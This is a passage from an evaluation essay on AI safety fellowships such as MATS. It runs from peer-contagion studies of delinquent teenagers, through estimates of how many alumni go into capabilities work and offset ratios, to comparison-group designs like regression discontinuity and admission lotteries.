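The summer camp comparison has a more basic flaw, selection bias, because the counselors decided which boys went to camp. If they sent boys who were already getting into trouble, the campers would have turned out worse than their partners even if camp had no effect. Dishion, McCord and Poulin checked whether, before the program, campers had looked more likely to become delinquent, and found no significant difference (41% against 33%). But those predictions were based on the boys' early family lives, so they would not reflect trouble that began during the program. Gottfredson adds that the check compared boys who ever went to camp with boys who never did, while the harm appeared only in boys who went repeatedly.

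Weiss and colleagues then pooled 66 studies of treatments for conduct problems. The studies covered 115 treatment groups, 53% of which brought young people together with their peers. On average, treated participants did better than untreated ones by 0.79 standard deviations in treatments with peer groups and by 0.68 in those without. Treated participants did worse than untreated ones in only 8% of the treatments with peer groups, against 12% of the others. Only one of 18 tests for harm from peer groups gave any support to the idea, and that marginal result disappeared when Weiss and colleagues left out studies with fewer than 50 participants.

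They also looked at the groups where harm seemed most likely, those made up entirely of aggressive or delinquent 10- to 14-year-olds. The average effect in these groups was 0.52, compared with 0.79 in the remaining studies, and 1 of 11 treatments had a negative effect, compared with 3 of 53. Neither difference was significant, but with only 11 treatments that is weak evidence of safety, and both differences are in the direction Dishion would have expected.

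The pooled studies have two other limits. Weiss and colleagues found clear signs that researchers had left unfavorable results unpublished. This would distort the comparison only if it happened more often with group treatments than with individual ones, which is possible, but there is no evidence that it did. The second limit seems more important. Of the group treatments, 87% used structured behavioral techniques, while the suspected harm arises when teenagers have nothing organized to do.

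Later research has narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. Gottfredson's team randomly assigned 447 students at five middle schools to either an after-school program or a monthly recreational event, and after a year found no significant difference in conduct. Observers also recorded how students reacted when others were defiant or behaved inappropriately. Peers rewarded 55% to 57% of this behavior during lessons, and 69% to 76% during recreation and snack time. So deviancy training does happen in such programs, and more of it happens in loosely organized time. It is less clear whether it changes later behavior. Gottfredson wrote in 2010 that all the research on deviancy training was still correlational, and called for an experiment in which some group leaders discourage approving talk about drugs and others allow it.

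Lochman, Dishion and colleagues (2015) came closer to a direct test in *Evidence-based preventive intervention for preadolescent aggressive children*. They randomly assigned schools to give aggressive children the same structured program in groups or one at a time. Children improved in both formats, but those with poor self-control probably do better in individual sessions. The trial had no untreated group, so some of the improvement may have come with age, but the comparison between the formats is sound.

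Weiss and colleagues therefore have the stronger case that well-run, structured groups do not generally make teenagers worse. Loosely supervised groups may still make them worse, and some children seem to gain less in a group than they would alone.

### Why the Cambridge-Somerville program might have done harm

Before McCord turned to the summer camps, she considered several other explanations. The boys might have come to see themselves as people who needed help, which criminologists call a labeling effect. They might have grown dependent on their counselors and suffered when the visits stopped. Or the attention might have raised their hopes and left them disappointed later in life.

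In 1981 McCord favored the explanation based on disappointed hopes. Gottfredson reports that this was the only one of McCord's ideas to find some support in the follow-up questionnaires, because men from the program were more often dissatisfied with their jobs and marriages. But fewer than half the men in each group had returned a questionnaire. Men from the program also had worse jobs, with 29% in white-collar or professional work against 43% of the control men, and a man with a worse job may dislike it regardless of what he once hoped for. A proper test would have required asking the boys in the 1940s what they hoped for.

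There is less evidence on labeling and dependence. The program included both "average" and "difficult" boys, which made public stigma less likely, but a boy could still have wondered why a counselor kept visiting him. The founders had planned ten years of help, but the program ended early, in 1945. If the boys had come to depend on their counselors and were harmed by losing them, some of the harm should have appeared soon afterwards, yet the 1948 search found only a slight difference in court records. This is only weak evidence against dependence, because court records would not have shown loneliness or resentment.

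Welsh and colleagues present deviancy training at the camps as the main explanation, but acknowledge that the counselors chose the campers. Weiss and colleagues object that bad company at camp should have led to crime within a few years, not three decades later. They also doubt that it could cause schizophrenia, which McCord counted among the bad outcomes. The camp explanation has the most striking number supporting it, but nobody has established that it or any of the others is correct.

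### From teenagers to research fellows

This research applies to AI safety fellowships only by analogy. Studies of teenage smoking cannot show how likely a fellowship is to push people into capabilities work, but they suggest one way it could happen and some mistakes to avoid when testing for it.

The analogy is weak in several ways. The Oregon program selected teenagers for their problems, while a fellowship selects people for their interest in safety, so fellows may well strengthen one another's commitment to it. Fellows are also adults, and Dishion thought peers were most dangerous in early adolescence. And capabilities jobs are legal and well paid, so a fellow might take one for the salary without encouragement from friends.

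In one respect, though, peer influence could be stronger in a fellowship than in group treatment. Weiss and colleagues argued that a few hours of group treatment add little to the time troubled teenagers already spend with delinquent friends. They thought harm most likely among those who did not yet have such friends. A physics graduate who has never met anyone from an AI company may be in a similar position, and a ten-week fellowship gives her far more time with her new peers than a weekly group would.

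A dark logic model for an invented fellowship might begin like this:

| How the step should help | How the same step could hurt |
|---|---|
| Fellows learn to run experiments on AI models | They acquire skills that capabilities teams also want |
| Mentors introduce them to people in the field | The introductions lead to capabilities jobs |
| Fellows encourage one another to work on safety | They teach one another to admire any job at a leading AI company |
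| A respected program appears on their CVs | Capabilities teams use it to find talented recruits |

### A complete harm hypothesis

The organizers could turn the third row of the table into a testable hypothesis. The numbers are illustrative, and a real program would choose its own before the first fellow arrives.

| Part | What the organizers write down |
|---|---|
| Harm | Fellows come to admire jobs at leading AI companies, and this raises the share who do capabilities work by at least 5 percentage points |
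| Main indicator | The percentage whose main job is capabilities work, as judged from job descriptions by people who don't know who was a fellow |
| Early indicator | How people rank a list of jobs, with safety and capabilities jobs at the same company listed separately |
| Comparison | Equally qualified applicants who lost a random draw for places |
| Time lag | Rankings at application and after ten weeks, and jobs after two years |
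| Refutation | The whole 95% interval for the difference in the main indicator lies below 5 points |

Listing the two kinds of job separately matters because leading AI companies also employ safety researchers, and a fellow who comes to admire one of these companies may want to join only its safety team.

A small program will find it hard to refute the hypothesis. Suppose that 20% of fellows and 20% of the comparison group end up in capabilities work. With 100 people in each group, the interval for the difference runs from about −11 to +11 points, so even a tie would not refute the hypothesis. The program would need about 500 people in each group to bring the upper limit just below 5 points. A program that can't reach that number could combine several years of data, or set a higher threshold and admit that it can rule out only large effects.

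Even a clear rise in capabilities work would not show that peers caused it, since new skills or a mentor's contacts could have the same effect. The organizers could test the role of peers by assigning fellows to shared offices at random. If 40% of fellows favor capabilities jobs when they apply, an office of ten will usually contain between two and six such fellows by chance. If peers matter, fellows in an office with six should move further toward those jobs than fellows in an office with two. One cohort would fill only about a dozen offices, so the organizers would need to combine several cohorts.

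This second test can't detect an influence that reaches every office equally, such as a popular speaker from an AI company. But it would help the organizers decide what to change. If more fellows went into capabilities work and their officemates made no difference, rearranging the cohort probably wouldn't help, and the organizers should look first at the mentors, the speakers and the job-search help.

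## Counting trainees who go into capabilities work

The share of a program's alumni who do capabilities work is the most direct evidence on whether the program supplies staff to the companies it worries about. MATS's figures for its own alumni range from 1.4% to what works out at about 10%. To judge which is nearer the truth, we need to know what MATS counted as a capabilities job, which alumni it reached and who sorted them into categories.

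### What counts as a capabilities job

People who work on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from an enormous body of text, clearly do capabilities work, but people in the field disagree about less clear-cut jobs. Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, said in a January 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that "all safety work is capabilities work". He reasoned that a model becomes more useful once it does what people want, which gives companies more reason to build a stronger one. Taken literally, this would put the capabilities share of every safety program at 100%, and nobody could use the figure to compare programs. A usable definition has to classify each job by its main result and leave the side effects of safety research for separate study.

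For *Anonymous advice*, the career service 80,000 Hours asked 22 people with varied views whether someone worried about AI should take a job that advances capabilities, and 11 replied. One thought the line between safety and capabilities was often too fuzzy to be useful. Another proposed a narrower category, "AGI-bottleneck" work, which removes an obstacle to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks). The main example was making large models more efficient to train, and most academic machine learning would not qualify. A third expert pointed to jobs that a list of researchers would miss, such as raising money for an AI company or publicizing its results in a way that creates hype.

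A program could handle this by publishing a narrow count and a broad one. The sorting below is one possibility.

| Job | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining research at a leading AI company | Capabilities | Capabilities |
| Research on a safety team at the same company | Safety | Safety |
| Building safety methods into the company's products | Safety | Capabilities |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities, when the results also guide training | Safety | Capabilities |
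| Raising money for the company | Other | Capabilities |
| University research on image generation | Other | Capabilities |

Some critics would count the company's safety team as capabilities work too, because it helps the company attract staff and reassure regulators. This objection applies to any role at the company, so the simplest response is to add a third count of all trainees employed by companies that build leading models. A reader asked MATS for this number in 2024.

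The third row reflects how leading AI companies divide safety work. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that these companies separate safety research from implementation. Implementation engineers have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, so doing the job well makes the model both safer and easier to sell.

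Whether evaluation work counts as safety or capabilities work depends on who uses the results and how. Suppose a team tests whether a model can break into computer systems. If managers use the score only to decide whether to release the model, the team is doing safety work. If the training team also uses the test to check that each new model is better at finding security flaws, the evaluators are helping to improve the ability they were testing for. Job descriptions rarely mention this, so the program has to ask how the results are used.

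### Finding alumni and sorting their jobs

The count should start from a list of everyone who entered the program, including dropouts, and should record their jobs at several fixed dates, such as two and five years later. After only one year, program staff can't tell a future safety researcher from someone who will stay in capabilities work for good. An expert who advised 80,000 Hours warned that people may join an AI company to learn, make friends there and come to believe that the risk is overblown. Another thought that junior staff would usually gain skills worth more to safety than the harm they did.

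Company websites, papers and professional profiles show where most people work, but not always what they do there. One alumnus reported in MATS's 2024 survey a new job at Anthropic as a "Member of Technical Staff", a title that AI companies give to both safety and capabilities staff. The job was on a team that studies model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misbehave.

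Asking alumni to classify their own work causes other problems. Three alumni of the programs the survey covered chose "working/interning on AI capabilities". One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and another did "alignment and pretraining" there. The third was at a startup incubator, working on startups meant to improve AI safety, which an outside judge might well have called safety work. In a reply to a reader, MATS said that alumni on safety teams at leading companies had generally chosen the safety category, although some had chosen capabilities as well.

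It would be better for two people to classify each job independently, without knowing who took part in the program. They should not be too impressed if they agree on most jobs. If each of them labeled 5% of the jobs "capabilities" at random, they would still agree on 90.5%. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 96% observed agreement, κ is only about 0.58, which would be a sign that the definitions need work.

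### The figures MATS has given

| When | Alumni covered | Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 72 respondents from the first four programs | 1.4% in capabilities work | MATS, in its survey report |
| Winter 2025–26 | Those who finished before 2025 | 80% in AI safety or security | MATS, in an announcement |
| 2026 | Not specified | 8 safety jobs for every capabilities job | A commenter writing of "our alumni" |
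| 2026 | Those who finished before 2026 | 75% in AI alignment, transparency and security | MATS, in its call for applicants |

The 2024 figure was originally 7%, or five people. Kidd corrected it to one person because two of the five had not finished the program by the survey's cutoff and two others had replied too late for the analysis. His correction also appears in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his LessWrong posts. Including the two late replies would have given 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but Kidd objected that this would mislead because several other alumni had also replied late. That is a fair objection to the 4.1%, although the two late respondents did have capabilities jobs.

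The 8 to 1 ratio comes from a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The commenter took it from "longitudinal MATS career data" and was replying to someone who had cited the 2024 survey as evidence that few alumni go into capabilities work. The phrase "our alumni" suggests the commenter works at MATS, and it was very likely Kidd, since the comment also revises an estimate he published in 2023.

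MATS announced that 80% of its earlier alumni work in safety or security, without saying what the rest do. If the ratio applies to the same people, about 10% do capabilities work and another 10% do something else. With the newer figure of 75%, the capabilities share would be about 9%. These estimates could easily be off by a few points, because the numbers behind them may not cover the same alumni.

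### What one person in 72 can show

The 2024 result is compatible with a much higher capabilities share, even if the people who replied were typical. The usual formula for a confidence interval gives −1.3% to 4.1%, and a negative share is impossible. Statisticians use an exact method for such small counts. For the upper limit, they look for the share p at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of finding one capabilities worker or none among 72 people:

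(1 − p)⁷² + 72p(1 − p)⁷¹ = 0.025

The solution is about 7.5%. The lower limit, found in a similar way, is 0.04%.

But the people who replied may not have been typical. MATS reported a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni, of whom about 85 did not reply. The share who did capabilities work could therefore be anywhere from 1 in 157 (0.6%), if none of the 85 did, to 86 in 157 (55%), if all of them did. These worst-case bounds hold regardless of why people did not reply. The two late replies raise the lower bound to 3 in 157, or 1.9%.

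It is very unlikely that all 85 went into capabilities work, but even a moderate difference between those who replied and those who did not could make the overall share much higher. If r is the capabilities share among those who did not reply, the share among all alumni is (1 + 85r)/157, which reaches 10% when r is about 17%. Alumni who had moved into capabilities work might easily have ignored a survey from a safety program, out of embarrassment or because they had lost touch. Unemployed alumni might have ignored it too, which would lower r.

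Survey researchers sometimes use people who reply late as a rough guide to those who never reply. Two of MATS's late respondents did capabilities work, compared with one of the 72 who replied on time. If ten people replied late, the two would be 20% of them, but two people are too few to conclude much from.

Tracing alumni through public sources narrows the bounds much more than refining the statistics would, because the gap between the best and worst case always equals the share of alumni nobody traced. With 95% of alumni traced, the gap would be 5 percentage points instead of 54.

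### Why the later figures look worse

Part of the apparent change comes from comparing a percentage with a ratio. In the 2024 survey, 49% of respondents worked or interned in alignment or control (methods for keeping untrustworthy AI systems from doing damage), and 29% did alignment research independently. The ratio of people in safety to people in capabilities was therefore about 56 to 1, or 35 to 1 without the independent researchers. The later ratio is 8 to 1, so capabilities work is between four and seven times as common, relative to safety work, as the survey suggested.

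Better tracing of alumni probably explains much of this. After the survey, Kidd wrote that MATS was separately researching where each alumnus had ended up, and the "longitudinal" data behind the 8-to-1 ratio presumably come from that research. If so, the later figure is more reliable, because it does not depend on which alumni chose to respond.

The passage of time may explain some of the rest. A few respondents had finished the program less than a year before the survey. Many were doing independent research, which people often do on short grants while looking for permanent work, and some may later have taken capabilities jobs. Newer cohorts may also differ from the first four. And if MATS staff rather than the alumni classified the later jobs, some people who had described their own work as safety may have been counted as working on capabilities.

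MATS could settle most of this by publishing a table showing how many alumni from each cohort are in each kind of job, how many it could not find, and the rules it used. Until then, about 10% is a more reasonable working estimate than 1.4%.

### How much safety work makes up for one capabilities researcher

Whether 8 to 1 is good or bad depends on how much weight each kind of work gets. The offset ratio, R, is the number of new capabilities researchers that one new safety researcher is assumed to make up for. If a program adds S safety researchers and C capabilities researchers, it does net good when R is greater than the break-even ratio, C/S.

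In 2023, MATS put the offset ratio at 5 to 10 in a reply to critics who feared that field-building was contributing to AI progress. It argued that most capabilities researchers work on things that matter little, such as image generation, and that safety research has more easy discoveries left to make. The 2026 comment that gave the 8-to-1 ratio raised the estimate to about 100 without offering a calculation, though it said 10 "isn't crazy".

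The table applies three offset ratios to three sets of numbers. It counts every alumnus as someone the program added to the field, but some would have taken the same jobs anyway. It therefore overstates both the program's benefit from safety jobs and its harm from capabilities jobs.

| Numbers used | Safety | Capabilities | Break-even ratio | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
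| 2024 survey as reported | 56 | 1 | 0.02 | Good | Good | Good |
| Ratio given in 2026 | 8 | 1 | 0.13 | Good | Good | Harm |
| 2024 survey, worst case | 56 | 86 | 1.5 | Good | Harm | Harm |

If eight trainees go into safety work for every one who goes into capabilities work, the program does more good than harm whether the offset ratio is 10 or 100. To show net harm, a critic has to argue that the offset ratio is below about 0.13, meaning that one capabilities researcher does at least eight times as much harm as one safety researcher does good. That is a strong claim, but there are ways to defend it.

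MATS's own estimate compares median, or typical, researchers. Two of the three alumni who reported capabilities work were doing pretraining at Anthropic, which is very different from image generation. If one such person speeds up AI as much as 100 typical capabilities researchers, an offset ratio of 10 falls to 0.1. But the same correction applies to safety researchers, and some MATS alumni have been far more productive than the typical researcher.

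A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* made another argument, about time, using an example with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a program adds 500 to each group, the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher falls from 10 to 7, which looks like progress. Suppose what matters is the number of safety researchers divided by the number of capabilities researchers, s/c. One more safety researcher raises this by 1/c, and one more capabilities researcher lowers it by about s/c². One safety researcher therefore offsets about c/s capabilities researchers. This offset ratio is 10 in the example, close to what MATS assumed.

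But this works only if more people can make up for less time. One of the experts consulted by 80,000 Hours believes that some safety problems need many years of sequential thought, and gave the example of a problem that takes 20 years to solve without AGI to study and 10 years with it. If the important problems are like that, a thousand extra safety researchers may not make up for a lost year, and the offset ratio could be close to zero. The ratio would also be low if most safety research is useless, as some people think. If safety research does harm, for instance by creating false reassurance, the ratio is negative.

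There are also reasons for a high ratio. Another expert in the same collection argued that a few extra people hardly matter because companies already have strong incentives to advance capabilities, and that it helps to have colleagues who take the risks seriously. For readers who think faster AI progress is good, a capabilities hire needs no offsetting.

Three kinds of evidence could narrow the range. Hiring managers could say how good their second choice was for each job an alumnus took, which would show how much the company gained by hiring the alumnus. Panels that include critics could judge what a random sample of alumni in safety and capabilities work had achieved after five years, without knowing which program trained them. Researchers could also study whether safety problems get solved faster when more people work on them. This evidence wouldn't produce one agreed number, but a program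 can already publish its break-even ratio for readers to compare with their own view.

In its 2023 reply, MATS also predicted that it was very unlikely to produce even one to five typical capabilities researchers per cohort. If the later share of about 10% holds for the 157 alumni of the first four programs, about 16 of them do capabilities work, or about four per program. So what MATS thought very unlikely has probably happened, and the case for the program now depends more on the offset ratio.

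### Skills, résumés and contacts

A program may also give trainees things that capabilities employers want. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports a survey from the third quarter of 2025 with 123 respondents. When asked how MATS had helped them, respondents named several benefits that are also useful outside safety work: research or technical skill (32 respondents), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21).

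*Where do MATS alumni go?* does not show what share of alumni go into capabilities work, because it has no separate category for that work. Its employment figures imply that about 95% of 106 respondents work in AI safety organizations and 81% in leading AI companies, so the two groups would have to overlap heavily. The analysis also needs careful handling because its summary ranks connections and résumés above skills, while its table ranks skills first. It is one of 31 analyses that MATS (2026) appears to have generated in May from internal records to help plan its next intake. The set names no author and is not on MATS's main website.

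The finding about skills and résumés is better supported, because MATS's own 2024 report is consistent with it. When alumni described how the program had helped them in job applications, 49% mentioned skills and 38% mentioned credentials that employers recognize. When the survey asked whether MATS had had any negative effects, one respondent said that they would probably not have gone into technical research without it, and that they were less than 70% sure the change was for the better.

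MATS has tried to discourage applicants who mainly want a career in AI. According to its 2023 reply, it advertised mostly through AI safety channels, required applicants to engage with hard questions about safety, and paid much less than an industry internship. Kidd later defended the low pay, arguing that willingness to give up salary is a good sign of commitment. Low pay should deter people who want money immediately, but it is less likely to deter someone who would accept a few months of it to improve their chances of a job at a leading AI company.

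A program could check how its benefits are used by asking alumni in both safety and capabilities work what got them hired. If those in capabilities work credit their mentors' introductions, the organizers can change how mentors make them. If they credit general research skill, the program can do little except train fewer people.

### Trainees who find no job in the field

A fellowship can also harm the people it trains by encouraging them to prepare for jobs they don't get. Kidd told Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that many people moved to the San Francisco Bay Area for AI safety in the summer of 2022 and "very few people got jobs". One respondent to the 2024 survey had been applying for safety positions for years and found living on short grants too stressful. Another called their MATS experience slightly negative overall because it left them feeling they had no place in the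 field.

In 2023, MATS responded to this problem by saying that alumni were founding organizations that would hire others, that more funders were likely to appear, and that people who returned to universities or industry could still do useful work. Much more money has since become available, and Kidd said in January 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year. But he also said that many people retrain to some extent and still cannot get hired. Organizations have money and vacancies, but they want people who can soon manage others.

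MATS's interviews in late 2025 support this account. Senior researchers can supervise only so many juniors, so organizations hire people who need little supervision and turn away promising beginners. The interviewees expected AI systems to take over more routine technical work and reduce demand for junior staff within two to five years. These were impressions from 23 conversations, mostly with people who do the hiring, and they may see the shortage of supervisors more clearly than faults in their own selection. Still, a program that doubles its intake without adding supervisors could leave more trainees unable to find work in the field.

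Programs also take up the time of people who never get a place. About 2,200 people applied for MATS's summer 2026 cohort, and about 120 received offers. If each of the others spent ten hours applying, their time adds up to about ten years of full-time work. Some applicants also give up valuable work elsewhere. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reported meeting dozens of people with experience in other good causes who seemed to feel pressure to switch to AI regardless of their skills.

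To measure these harms, a program would need to ask former trainees and unsuccessful applicants about their income, debts, months without work and state of mind, and whether they could return to their old careers. The answers could also help explain why some trainees go into capabilities work, since someone who has spent a year learning to train AI models and cannot find a safety job has skills that other AI employers will pay for. The program could ask alumni in capabilities jobs whether they had applied for safety jobs first. If many had, adding supervisors at safety organizations might reduce the share of alumni in capabilities work more than stricter admissions would.

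## Finding out what applicants would have done without the program

If about 10% of MATS alumni do capabilities work, some of them would have done it without the program, and the same goes for the much larger number who work in safety. To find out how many, evaluators need a comparison group, which selective programs could draw from the applicants they reject.

### What 17 programs have published

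In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters looked for comparison groups at 17 programs, including MATS, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp and Anthropic's fellowship. She is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programs. She used AI to find each program's published results, then checked every figure against the live page.

| What she looked for | Programs out of 17 |
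|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort ran | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind the results | 2 |
| Caveats about method next to the main figure | 2 |

The programs that discussed what participants would have done otherwise had asked the participants themselves. BlueDot Impact said that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but it didn't define such a role or give the number of graduates. Talos, a fellowship, published its figure of 70% (58 of 83 alumni) only in an appeal for donations. Thomas-Walters counted at least $70 million in funding for programs of this kind. One of the 17, Kairos, had just raised $50 million with the help of what it called a "shallow retrospective" on about 80 people.

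The audit covers only what programs publish. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times and never shared the results. Those investigations may be good, but outsiders can't tell whether any used a comparison group.

Chris Clay had noticed the gap before Thomas-Walters did. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, he went through the profiles of more than 600 participants and alumni of nine fellowships. His preliminary result was that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. He called counterfactual impact "The Golden Egg" and asked for collaborators to study it. As far as Thomas-Walters could tell, nobody had studied it.

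### Would the person, or someone equally good, have got there anyway?

Thomas-Walters argues that a trainee's new job adds to the field only if the trainee would not otherwise have entered it and the employer would not otherwise have hired someone equally good. Suppose 100 alumni have safety jobs, and 40 of them would not have entered the field without the program. If employers would otherwise have filled half of those 40 jobs with equally good people, the program has added 20 people's worth of work, not 100.

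Programs have some weak evidence on the first part. In MATS's alumni survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but "possibly" covers a wide range of likelihoods. Thomas-Walters was more struck by the 30% who said they would have taken part without a stipend, since people that motivated might well have entered the field without the program. This is suggestive, but someone willing to work unpaid may still have nobody to work with.

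None of the 17 programs had published anything on what employers would have done without their alumni. The closest Thomas-Walters found was a remark by 80,000 Hours that in 15 of its headhunting cases the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate. She suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire an alumnus, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the alumnus had not applied. It would also help to know how long vacancies stay open and how often employers have to advertise them again. She cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programs in 2026, roughly twice as many as worked in the whole field in 2025. With that many beginners looking for work, employers can probably replace most junior candidates easily.

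The same test applies to harm, and its second part could make a program look worse as well as better. If safety organizations have a fixed number of posts and plenty of good applicants, an extra trainee who joins one mostly displaces someone else. But a company that hires every good engineer it can find grows by one when a trainee joins. If both are true, much of the program's benefit would disappear and the harm would remain.

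Kidd objected that MATS mainly tries to get people into safety careers sooner, not to recruit people who would never have entered them. Evaluators can account for this by checking at several dates how many fellows and how many people in the comparison group work in safety. If the share is much higher among fellows after six months but the same in both groups after three years, the program got people into safety jobs sooner but did not change how many ended up in them.

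### Regression discontinuity on admission scores

Suppose a fellowship scores its applicants from 0 to 100 and admits everyone with 70 or more. An applicant with 71 is probably no better than one with 69, but only one of them becomes a fellow. Regression discontinuity is a design that compares people just above and just below such a cutoff. The steps are:

1. Choose the outcomes before looking at any data. Thomas-Walters proposes full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure. Neither would reveal harm, so evaluators should add capabilities work.
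2. Collect each applicant's score and the admission decision, and find out from public sources where the applicants work now.
3. Plot the outcome against the score, and fit one line to the applicants below the cutoff and another to those above it.
4. Compare the heights of the two lines at the cutoff. If the upper group's line meets it at 58% in safety jobs and the lower group's at 45%, the estimated effect of admission is 13 percentage points.

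The key assumption is that without the fellowship, outcomes would change smoothly as scores rise past 70. This fails if staff raise a favorite's score from 69 to 71. Evaluators can look for this by checking whether unusually many scores fall just above the cutoff. The assumption also fails if something else changes at 70, for example if another program automatically accepts everyone above that score. Separately, fitting straight lines to a curved relationship can make the curve look like a jump.

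Noisy scores help, because luck then decides more of who lands on which side of the cutoff. But the score also has to decide who gets in, and at MATS it mostly doesn't. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 804 applicants for the summer 2026 cohort reached review by mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waitlist. The score mainly determined who reached the mentors, and was a mediocre predictor of whom they ranked. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* shows that in the main research track, a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

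The score cutoff is almost useless for an evaluation. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had reached them by the normal route, so people just above the cutoff missed out on the fellowship, just like people below it. The mentors ranked five of another 14 applicants, who had reached them through exceptional results on a coding test.

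When a score cutoff only partly decides admission, evaluators can estimate the effect of admission by dividing the jump in the outcome at the cutoff by the jump in the share admitted. If passing the cutoff raises the chance of admission by 50 percentage points and the share in safety jobs by 5 points, the effect of admission is 5/0.5, or 10 points. This method can't give a useful estimate for MATS, because the jump in admissions at its score cutoff is close to zero.

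The mentors' own lists are more promising. Each mentor or team ranked its applicants, and those at the top got offers while those lower down went on the waitlist. For each list, an evaluator could compare the lowest-ranked applicants who got offers with the highest-ranked applicants on the waitlist, then average the results over all the lists.

### What winning a grant did for Dutch scientists

In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) made this kind of comparison among applicants for a €250,000 Dutch grant for researchers who had recently finished a PhD. Committees ranked the proposals, and every winner had a higher score than every loser. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

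| Later outcome | Narrow losers | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the next, mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years after applying | 19% | 28% |

Eight years later, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in research funding than the narrow losers, not counting the original grant. Applicants in neighboring ranks elsewhere on the lists did not differ significantly in later funding, which is good evidence that the grant, not ability, caused the gap at the cutoff. The grant had no visible effect on publications or citations, so there was no measurable sign that it had improved the winners' research.

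Part of the reason is that the rejected applicants applied for the mid-career grant less often. If they had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate of about 25%, roughly 15% of them would have won it instead of 10%. The Dutch effect may also be larger than usual. In a comparison covering 14 grant programs in Europe and North America, about 20% of applicants just above the funding cutoff later won further funding, compared with 18% of those just below it, and that difference could be due to chance.

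Discouragement among rejected applicants can make an AI safety program look helpful when it isn't. A cutoff study compares admission with rejection, but without the program nobody would be rejected. Suppose half of the applicants near the cutoff would work in safety if there were no fellowship, but rejection discourages some of them, so only 45% of those rejected do. If the fellowship has no effect on the people it admits, 50% of them will work in safety, and the study will show a benefit of 5 percentage points, even though the program has helped nobody and has driven some people out of the field. The number driven out could be large, because the program rejects many more people than it admits.

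Programs could test for this without withholding any places. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* observes that many organizations send the same letter to every rejected applicant, including those who nearly got in. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how near they were to the threshold. A program could tell a random half of the applicants who scored just below the cutoff how close they came, and see whether more of them stay in the field than in the other half.

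### A lottery among near-equal applicants

A lottery needs fewer assumptions than a cutoff study. Staff or mentors first accept the applicants they are sure they want and reject those they are sure they don't. That might leave 40 acceptable people for the last 20 places. The program draws lots among the 40, then looks up all of them two years later and compares those who won with those who lost. It counts everyone in the group the draw put them in, even a winner who drops out or a loser who gets in next time, because people who switch are not a random sample.

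The program has to be willing to take any of the 40. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* suggests that it would lose little by doing so. In three past cohorts, information from the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in how mentors later rated their fellows, and the analysis calls fine ranking within the top fifth "largely guesswork". These figures make selection look worse than it is because they cover only people who were admitted, and applications would probably predict more if weaker applicants had also taken part. But a lottery among similar applicants only requires that staff cannot reliably tell them apart, and the evidence for that is fairly convincing.

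A bigger difficulty is that people who lose the draw can apply again. About 26% of applicants for MATS's summer 2026 cohort had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, and mentors ranked 15% of them, compared with 6% of first-time applicants. If a fifth of the people who lose a draw get in later and benefit as much as the winners did, a true effect of 15 points will look like 12. Others will join a different fellowship, so the study will measure what one program adds to a field that already has many. A funder of that program needs to know this, but the result could make field-building as a whole look less effective than it is.

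Commenters on the audit also thought lotteries unfair, because the best applicant to a course might lose a place by chance. Programs can avoid most of this objection by drawing lots only among borderline applicants or by announcing the rules before anyone applies. One commenter proposed giving the losers a certificate saying that they had qualified but lost the draw. That would be kind, but it would improve their résumés, which is part of what the program offers, and so make the program's effect look smaller.

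### Following up near-miss applicants

The simplest option is to look up the last 50 people admitted and the first 50 turned away, and compare their jobs. Evaluators need to know only how the program ranked applicants and where they work now, and they don't have to fit any lines or change how the program admits people. A commenter suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to fill in a survey. For 745 people that would cost about $37,000, less than a thousandth of what Kairos raised.

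The people admitted were rated slightly higher, so some of the gap would have existed without the program. For safety jobs, this probably makes the program look more effective than it is, so it would be worrying if fellows were no more likely to get them than the people turned away. For capabilities jobs, the bias could go either way, because stronger applicants may be more committed to safety but are also the people capabilities teams would most like to hire.

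Rejected applicants are also harder to find. If a program traces 95% of its fellows but only 60% of the applicants it narrowly rejected, the difference in tracing could easily be bigger than the program's effect. It is better to search public sources for both groups in the same way and add a survey only for what those sources leave out.

Applicants supplied their information for an admission decision, so programs can't automatically reuse old scores for research. Thomas-Walters says programs need either new consent or a documented assessment that the research is a legitimate use of the data, and that they should remove names before the analysis. Future application forms could include a checkbox for consent to research.

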